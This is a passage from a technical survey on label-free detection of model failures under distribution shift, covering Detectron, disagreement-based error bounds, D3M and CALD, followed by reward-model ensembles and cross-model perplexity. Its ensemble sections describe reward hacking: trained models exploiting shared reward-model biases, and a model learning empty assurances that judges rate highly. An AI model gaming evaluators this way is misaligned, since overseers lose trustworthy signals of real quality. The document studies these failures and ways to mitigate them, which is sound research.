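Let h be the main model. If g is the true labelling, the disagreement rate is simply the main model's error rate, which gives an exact identity:

error on new data = error on familiar data + Δ(main model, truth)

The last term is unknown without labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the truth with a surrogate trained to make Δ as large as possible. They then assume that the true labelling produces no larger a rise in disagreement than this surrogate does:

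Δ(main model, truth) ≤ Δ(main model, surrogate)

Substituting this into the identity bounds the error. The rates come from samples, so the bound also needs a margin for bad luck. With n_S familiar examples, n_T new inputs and an accepted failure probability δ,

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + Δ(main model, surrogate) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values is likely to fall from its expected value. The familiar data have more weight in the square root because each familiar example affects both the measured error and the measured disagreement.

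Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 21% of new ones. Disagreement rises by 18 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the sampling term adds 3.4 points, so the error rate on the new data is at most 26.4%. With only 200 new inputs, the sampling term grows to 11.2 points and the bound to 34.2%. Bounding the error therefore takes much more data than Detectron needs to raise an alarm.

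### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

No method can bound the error after an arbitrary shift without some assumption, because the correct answers on the new data could be anything. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the surrogate's labels make the main model look at least as bad as the true labels do. They argue that this is reasonable and should usually hold, because the surrogate is trained to make the main model look bad, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose.

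Apart from the sampling margin, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the argument only restates the bound in a form that is easier to judge. An engineer has to decide whether a surrogate of this type could plausibly disagree with the main model as much as the true labels do.

Rosenfeld and Garg use simple linear classifiers as surrogates. Each takes as input either the main model's internal features or its raw category scores, which contain less information. A surrogate that uses the scores can disagree with the main model in fewer ways, so the bound is tighter but more likely to fail.

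They tested the method on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table shows the average gap between each estimate and the true error rate, in percentage points, and how often the true error rate was no higher than the estimate. It separates main models trained in the ordinary way, or with most methods of adapting to new data, from those trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes the network represent familiar and new inputs similarly.

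| Estimate | Gap, most models | Held, most models | Gap, domain-adversarial | Held, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's confidence, with a threshold | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Bound from internal features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Bound from raw scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75% |
| Bound from raw scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 42% |

The confidence method was more accurate on average but underestimated the error on most shifts. The bound from internal features never underestimated it, but was about 28 points too high. If the true error rate were 10%, a typical bound would be 38%, and an operator might take a good model out of service. The bound from raw scores is a more useful compromise for ordinary models.

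Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures that occur with domain-adversarial training. If the network represents familiar and new inputs in the same way, a linear surrogate can't agree with the main model on one group and disagree with it on the other. The measured discrepancy is then small even if the main model is often wrong.

The bound can also be too cautious where the old and new data overlap, because the surrogate is trained both to agree and to disagree with the main model on similar inputs. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) found that the surrogate tends to disagree more than necessary there. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell new inputs from familiar ones and give less weight to disagreement on inputs that look familiar. The resulting bounds were tighter on several datasets and still reliably covered the true error.

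### Training losses that miss disagreement

The bound fails if training doesn't find the surrogate that disagrees most. In the example above, suppose the true rise in error is 18 points but the surrogate shows a rise of only 10. The bound would be 18.4%, below the true error rate of 23%, so poor training would make the result look more precise even though it is wrong.

A network can't train directly on a disagreement rate, because the rate jumps whenever an answer changes. Detectron uses the smooth loss given earlier instead. Rosenfeld and Garg use another,

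log( 1 + e^(s_y − s̄) )

where s_y is the surrogate's raw score for the main model's answer and s̄ is its average score for the other categories. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that neither loss is Bayes consistent when there are more than two categories. A loss is Bayes consistent if reaching its best possible value, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, also achieves the real goal. For these losses, even perfect training may leave the disagreement discrepancy below its maximum.

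Where familiar and new data overlap, Detectron's loss can favor a surrogate that agrees with the main model when it should disagree. Suppose there are ten categories, familiar and new data count equally in the loss, and one kind of image is 25% more common in the new data. Disagreeing on these images adds more disagreement on the new data than on the familiar data, so the best surrogate should disagree on them. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the surrogate gives the main model's category a probability of 44% and each of the other nine about 6%. The main model's category is still the most likely, so the surrogate agrees with the main model.

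With ten categories, Detectron's loss has this fault for inputs that are 1 to 9 times as common in the new data as in the old. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is 1 to 1.8 times. The fault disappears with two categories, so it did not affect Detectron's original tests on tissue images and heart disease.

Marchant and colleagues propose a simpler loss, where q_y is the probability that the surrogate gives the main model's answer:

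−log(1 − q_y)

In the example, this loss is also lowest when q_y is 44%, but it doesn't require an even split of the other 56%, so one other category can receive all of it and become the surrogate's answer. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that the new loss is Bayes consistent for any number of categories. But an even split gives exactly the same loss and leaves the main model's category the most probable, so the guarantee appears to depend on how the surrogate divides the remaining probability.

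Marchant and colleagues' new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and main model from Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments. They also altered images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. With half of the new images altered, their loss found the largest discrepancy in every case. But with either Rosenfeld and Garg's loss or the new one, the bound failed more often than δ allows when δ was small, so the assumption can still fail even with a better loss.

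The new loss also improved Detectron on the heart data when the task was to predict one of five severity levels. The table gives the AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones.

| Patients in the batch | Detectron's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

### D3M: sampling answers instead of retraining

Detectron trains new surrogates for every batch and needs the original training data each time. Training five surrogates for CIFAR-10 took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, but a hospital may not be allowed to keep the training records on the machine that runs the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed D3M, which avoids both requirements.

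The main model is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer outputs a normal distribution over the raw score of every category instead of a single score. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises distributions that differ greatly from a standard starting distribution. The model predicts the category with the highest average probability.

To calibrate, D3M draws a batch of m familiar inputs from held-out data and generates 5,000 random sets of answers to it. For each set, it samples raw scores from the last layer, converts them to probabilities and uses those to pick a category at random for each input. It then records the highest rate at which any of the 5,000 sets disagrees with the main model's answers. Repeating this with 1,000 familiar batches gives a distribution of these highest rates, called Φ.

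**Deploy.** D3M computes the largest disagreement rate for a new batch in the same way and raises an alarm if

largest rate on the new batch ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of Φ

With α = 0.10, the threshold is the disagreement rate that about 100 of the 1,000 familiar batches reach, so an unshifted batch should cause a false alarm about 10% of the time.

Sampling takes much less compute than training but is a weaker search for disagreement. D3M samples the scores for each input separately, so a set of sampled answers may not match any single model that fits the training data. The disagreement rate depends largely on the main model's uncertainty. Suppose that, for each input in a batch of 50, a sampled answer has a 95% probability of matching the main model's. A random set of answers differs from the main model's on 2.5 inputs on average, and the maximum across 5,000 sets is about 10. If a shift lowers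 the probability to 85%, the maximum rises to about 18, which can cause an alarm. If the shift makes the main model wrong but leaves the probability at 95%, the maximum stays at about 10.

The next table shows how often D3M flagged the three harmful shifts. The ± figures are standard deviations across ten runs, in percentage points.

| Inputs in the batch | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
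|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

D3M works well on all three with batches of 100 or more inputs. With smaller batches, its heart disease results vary so much between runs that an operator could not rely on any one calibration.

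The figures are also somewhat favourable to D3M. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out familiar data was below 10%, a check an operator could repeat. But they chose settings that detected the known shifts well, which nobody can do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also compare D3M at α = 0.10 with Detectron figures identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% false-alarm rate.

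### Hospital records and a harmless shift

The test of D3M on hospital records is valuable because it includes a shift that did little harm. The records are GEMINI data, according to Nguyen and colleagues' project page, and cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The main model used about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days.

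In one experiment, the model was trained on older records and then applied to later ones in half-year batches up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, but several methods that measure only how far the data have shifted often did. In the other experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied to batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M raised alarms more often as that share grew.

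This supports the claim that disagreement indicates harm better than distance from the training data does. But the evidence comes from only one harmless shift, and the age groups are an extreme case. About 0.8% of the younger patients had the outcome the model predicts, compared with 7.8% of the oldest group.

D3M needs a trainable last layer, so it can't monitor a classifier that receives its task through a prompt. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without any training. Its method, CALD, briefly trains only the model's output module to disagree with the original model on the new batch while staying accurate on a small labelled set of familiar examples, then measures the loss on those examples. If the new batch is also familiar, the two goals conflict and the loss stays high.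 The goals hardly interfere when the batch is very different, so the loss falls, and CALD raises an alarm when it is unusually low.

On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and had the best balance on harmless ones. With K calibration rounds and fixed settings, its false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). This guarantee does not cover the main comparison, where one setting was tuned using known shifted data. The theory behind the detection signal applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was checked.

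### Errors that no amount of trained disagreement reveals

All these methods assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, and 15% of its patients change category although their test results look the same as before. The main model's error rate could rise from 5% to 20%, but since the inputs look the same, Detectron would flag them only at its false-alarm rate. A more general error bound from Mishra and Liu allows for such a change. It adds a term for how badly the best single labelling fits both the old and the new answers, but calculating that term requires labels for the new data.

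A surrogate also can't reveal an error that its type of model can't express. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane whose true categories are separated by a curve. When the main model and the surrogates can draw only straight lines, no surrogate that fits the training data disagrees with the main model on the new points. Simple curves allow disagreement on distant points but not on nearer ones, and more complex curves allow it on both. But a very flexible surrogate can disagree after almost any shift, including a harmless one.

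The choice of surrogate would matter for the earlier images that pair a digit with a vehicle, where ordinary networks use only the digit. Suppose the new data pair them at random. If Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate uses only the main model's raw scores, and those scores depend only on the digit, it has no information about the vehicle and can't agree with the main model on the familiar images while disagreeing on the new ones. The bound then stays near zero, apart from the sampling term, even though the true error rate is 50%. Detectron retrains the whole network and could in principle learn to use the vehicle, although a small batch and early stopping may prevent it.

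Even with a suitable surrogate, the test can fail at any batch size, as Nguyen and colleagues prove for an idealised version of D3M. It fails when models that fit the training data can disagree with the main model as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. A harmful shift then triggers hardly more alarms than no shift. This is less likely when the main model is more accurate, because models that fit the training data can then disagree with it less on familiar inputs.

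### The delay of a batch test

A batch test can't give a warning until the batch is full. At a clinic that sees 20 patients a day, a batch of 50 takes two and a half days and a batch of 200 takes ten. By then, the main model has already classified every patient in the batch. A disagreement score for each input lets the clinic stop a doubtful output before anyone uses it.

Smaller batches shorten the wait but cause more frequent false alarms. The table shows this trade-off, estimated from Detectron's disagreement results on heart disease. The estimates assume that a shift begins at the start of a batch and that each batch has the same independent chance of triggering an alarm.

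| Patients in each batch | Shifted batches flagged | Average patients until a true alarm | Average patients between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 42 | 200 |
| 20 | 57% | 35 | 400 |
| 50 | 82% | 61 | 1,000 |

False alarms are less frequent and true alarms come sooner with batches of 20 than with batches of 10. Going from 20 to 50 makes false alarms less than half as frequent, but a true alarm takes 26 patients longer on average. If a shift develops gradually, early batches contain a mix of familiar and new patients, which would probably add to the delay.

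*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats this delay as part of the problem. In its setting, data arrive one step at a time, and a good monitor must limit false alarms while reducing the average time to detect a harmful shift. Detectron and D3M set the false-alarm rate for a single batch, so an operator who tests every day will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing changes.

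An operator can use both kinds of warning together, with a score for each input to send individual cases to a human immediately and a batch test to detect a change too small to stand out in any one case. After a batch alarm, the operator could first label the inputs on which the surrogates most easily learned to disagree with the main model, since Ginsberg and colleagues found more errors among them. Estimating the error rate still requires labels for a random sample, because the disputed inputs are not typical of the batch.

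## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

Detectron and D3M are designed to detect shifts with external causes, such as a new hospital or older patients. When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, the training itself causes the shift, and it moves the language model's outputs towards those that the reward model scores wrongly.

The scoring network is called a reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual Bradley-Terry model,

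probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of two points therefore predicts that people choose A 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

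An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and both methods use only the score. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the trained language model may concentrate on answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the reward model's past accuracy does not guarantee that its scores are right. In atomic simulations, bad forces lead to strange arrangements by accident, whereas here the optimisation selects for the errors. The typical result is reward hacking, or overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality levels off and then falls.

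Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's answers become less typical of the original model. The penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones. An ensemble of reward models could restrain the language model only where the scores are doubtful.

### Disagreement as a brake

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same prompt:

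| Answer | Scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one | 6.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Overrated by all | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

If only the top two answers are available, the mean still picks the overrated one, because its single score of 6.0 outweighs its two low ones. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty both pick the sound answer. If the bottom answer is also available, all three rules pick it. It has the same variance as the sound answer, so even a very large variance penalty would not change that.

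The members' scores must also be on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them −1 and −2, both rank the first answer higher, but the spread between the models is large and the second model always gives the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the scores of the two answers in each pair to sum to zero.

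Averaging alone can be enough when members make different errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a small simulated world with two rooms, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The training data hardly covered the outer room, and single reward networks gave some places there falsely high scores. Some new agents trained on such a network earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks lowered the false scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data.

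### A test with a simulated human

Human ratings are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It supplied the preferences for training, and its scores later served as the measure of the answers' true quality. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the ensembles had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained from the same pretrained network on the same data with different random seeds. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version of the experiment with 25% of the preference labels reversed.

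With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising the variance between its scores prevented overoptimisation with or without noisy labels. Taking the mean score did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

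Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on the members' mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Training on the mean score therefore moved the language model towards answers that the members disagreed about, and the penalty largely prevented this.

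The weak point of this test is that it uses a 7-billion-parameter model to simulate the human. If reward models in general overrate some kind of answer, this model may overrate it too, and the experiment would then score those answers as better than they are.

### Members that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human judgements instead. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each copy five separate times for each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

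The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Differences in pretraining that hardly affected accuracy on familiar data strongly affected which summary the models chose from many candidates.

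The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The table shows how often the answer with the highest mean score beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Win rate | Single reward model | Members differ in fine-tuning only | Members differ from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
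| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Separate pretraining roughly doubled the gain from ensembling on the summaries but helped less on the assistant task. The difference was greater under reinforcement learning, which moves the language model much further from its starting point. The next table gives the larger model's score for assistant answers when the reward models had 220 million parameters.

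| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Differ in fine-tuning only | Differ from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, the choice of ensemble hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened, quality collapsed first with a single reward model and then with the ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. With the more varied ensemble, quality held up under weaker penalties but eventually fell too.

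The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. The ensembles also did better in this evaluation, but it showed more reward hacking than the evaluation with the larger reward model.

The two studies differ on how to combine the scores. In this one, the mean usually matched or beat the cautious rules, which did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed when small reward models learned from noisy labels. The cautious rules probably help most when the ensemble members make large errors.

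### Faults that every member shared

Even the ensembles with separate pretraining let several faults through, because all their members rewarded them:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant answers in the human data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
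- **Missing detail.** News summaries trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no figures can't get one wrong.

The length and copying faults exaggerated people's slight preference for longer summaries and more copying. The lists are more worrying because the researchers found no preference for them in the data. The ensemble members seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, yet underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation takes the language model. The force models for carbon failed similarly when researchers compressed the crystals.

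Simple statistics such as average length would have revealed all of these faults, but only to someone who already knew what to measure.

### Adding members converges on the shared bias

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show mathematically why a larger ensemble doesn't remove such faults. Their starting point is a known formula for the best language model obtainable with reward r and a KL penalty of weight β:

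new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

If the reward model overrates an answer by d points, the answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers is multiplied by e^(d/β). For an error of one point, this factor is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small scoring error can dominate the outcome when the penalty is weak.

Suppose the same training procedure independently produces n reward models, and the language model learns from their mean score. As n grows, the mean approaches the procedure's expected score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the language model's true quality approaches that of one trained directly on the expected score, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

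Adding members to the ensemble solves the problem if the expected score equals the true quality. But suppose the training procedure overrates lists by one point on average, and each member's own error has a standard deviation of one point. Averaging four members reduces the standard deviation of this error to 0.5 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1. Lists are still overrated by one point, and the language model converges on the policy that best exploits this.

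Even without a shared bias, the theorem gives little guidance on how many members are enough, because it multiplies the gap by a constant that can grow exponentially as β falls. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about 5 billion. The paper explains the earlier results but does not test the rate, since it contains no experiments with ensembles.

### What a limited search can exploit

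Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each member's error on an answer into a common part c and an independent part u, like the shared and individual errors of the force models. In the simplest version of their model, with J members,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

An ensemble of four members with a common variance of 1 and an own variance of 0.1 has an expected disagreement of 0.075, and the error of its mean has a variance of 1.025. If the common variance is 0 and the own variance is 2, the expected disagreement is 20 times as high, at 1.5, but the ensemble is safer because the error variance is only 0.5.

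No formula can recover the members' shared error from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality were h points lower and every member's error h points higher, the scores would be the same. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a verified answer.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage when a language model generates K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected amount by which the chosen answer's score overstates its quality satisfies

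expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

The expected loss in true quality relative to the best of the K answers is at most twice as large. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the mean score's error. The table gives the bound, in standard deviations of one member's error, when half of each member's error variance is common to all members.

| Members | Best of 32 answers | Best of 12,500 answers |
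|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Going from four members to an unlimited number lowers the bound by only about a tenth. But the bound also grows slowly as the search expands, and searching nearly 400 times as many answers raises it by about two thirds.

That slow growth depends on two assumptions. The first is that large errors are no more common than a bell curve allows. A rare but hugely overrated phrase would violate this. The second is that this limit on errors still holds as the search adapts to earlier scores. Reinforcement learning can break the second assumption by teaching the language model to repeat whatever the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to training that keeps changing the language model in this way.

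The researchers measured real models and found that four ensemble members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 1.8. These figures may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all members.

They also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. Selecting from 32 candidate answers by the ensemble's mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. Individual members did 2.8 percentage points worse on average. Taking the lowest score, penalising the spread or weighting the members by their error correlations did not reliably beat the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the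 problems, so the test could have missed small differences.

### Different data and different designs

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, pretraining the ensemble members separately reduced the errors they shared, even though every member had the same design and the same kind of data. Members with less in common might share even fewer errors.

The choice of pretrained network seems to matter more than that of preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same data with the same settings. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. Switching to another preference dataset made little difference. Training on about 100,000 preference pairs largely closed the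 gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either one and a third family, Qwen.

An ensemble of Llama and Gemma reward models would therefore disagree more than one built from either family alone. But some of that disagreement would not indicate error. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world, and penalising disagreement would discourage both. Christian and colleagues did not test whether the families share other faults, such as a preference for lists.

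Making an ensemble more varied can also add weak reward models to it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small language model on school mathematics against one judge at a time, with no access to the correct answers. Late in training, a Qwen judge accepted 47% of the wrong answers, a Llama judge 76% and an OLMo judge 89%, although all three had 7 to 8 billion parameters. In image editing, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that removing a weak reward model from a mixed ensemble improved results, despite the loss of variety.

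In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build variety into a single reward model. They copy some of its layers eight times, let most of the copies specialise in different kinds of input, and then merge the copies by averaging their weights. With a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, this generally gave better answers than ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seeds, whichever of Coste and colleagues' three rules was used to combine the scores. Answer quality still declined after its peak, and the merged network gives only one score, so there is no disagreement from which to estimate uncertainty.

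The most direct test of ensembles that mix model families is discouraging. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen model on school mathematics using four evaluators from different families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Each evaluator estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms. This average already penalises disagreement, since three evaluators at 99% and one at 1% produce the same reward as all four at 31%. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The Qwen model had learned reasoning templates that most of the evaluators rated highly. With a single evaluator, the templates had included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

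A small amount of outside evidence worked better. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator, the model being trained, and included the true answer in its prompt for some training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

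## A second language model as a check on the first

Rentschler and Roberts could put true answers in a prompt because their training problems came with answers. When a language model answers users' questions, nobody has the true answers, and the easiest warning signals to collect come from the model itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. High average entropy of these probabilities over an answer is one warning signal, but the entropy is low whenever the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step, whether or not the answer is true. Another signal is self-consistency, which the operator measures by asking the same question several times with random sampling and checking how often the answers match. This helps only if the errors vary between samples. If a model gives a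 wrong date a probability of 95%, all ten of ten samples will give that date about 60% of the time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, using 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. By these figures, about seven in ten of its errors were consistent answers. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's consistent answers were wrong. A few of the answer keys may be wrong, which would make these error rates somewhat too high. Self-consistency was still somewhat informative, as its rank correlation with correctness was positive in all twelve comparisons, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

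A better statistic is unlikely to get much more information out of repeated answers from one model. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network on labelled examples to find the best possible use of ten such answers, and the best existing self-consistency scores performed nearly as well. Adding answers from a second model improved the best achievable performance, even when the second model was weaker.

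### What counts as a shift when the training data are secret

Fog is obviously a distribution shift for a steering network trained in sunshine. But developers rarely disclose the vast collections of text they use to train language models, so an operator usually can't tell whether a question is unlike the training data or appears in it word for word. The safest examples of shift are questions about information the training data can't contain, such as events after the data was collected or a company's private documents.

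Most of the tests below use public benchmarks that are several years old: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, with or without a passage to read) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These tests measure how well a surrogate detects errors, but they provide little evidence about whether it would still detect them under distribution shift.

### Cross-model perplexity

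Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the surrogate read the main model's answer without writing one of its own. In a single pass, the surrogate computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) summarises these probabilities:

CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_v(token t, given the question and the earlier tokens) )

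Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_v is the surrogate's probability. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. Suppose the year is a single token and the surrogate assigns 2% to "1942" and 95% to the correct "1941". The perplexity is then 1/0.02 = 50 for the wrong answer, compared with about 1.05 for the right one.

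Averaging weakens the signal in longer answers. If the same 2% token appears with 29 others that each have a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.26, compared with 1.11 if all 30 tokens had a probability of 90%.

The same pass also gives cross-model entropy (CME), which is the entropy of the surrogate's prediction at each position, averaged over positions. CME ignores which token the main model wrote at each position. For a one-token answer, it therefore measures only how unsure the surrogate is about the question and doesn't compare the two models' answers. A surrogate that is sure of "1941" has low entropy even when the main model has written "1942".

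Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per benchmark. The table shows the mean AUROC for detecting the main model's errors.

| | Main model's entropy | Main model's perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
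| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, CMP beat the other signals for 12 of the 15 pairs. The most striking result was for OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, where CMP had an AUROC of 0.896 and OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing.

The gains on GSM8K were small. The signal may be diluted over a long solution, although scoring only the tokens of the final number lowered mean AUROC from 0.663 to 0.618 in a separate test of eight pairs. Another likely cause is that the surrogate reads the faulty reasoning before the final number, which makes the wrong answer a natural continuation, as 54 is after a line containing 7 × 8 = 54.

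*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reduces the dilution differently, by averaging only the 100 largest token-level disagreements in each solution. This average predicted failures on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.817 for the main model's entropy averaged over the 100 tokens where it was highest. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the figures were 0.773 and 0.718. The advantage is modest partly because disagreement peaked largely where the main model was already uncertain.

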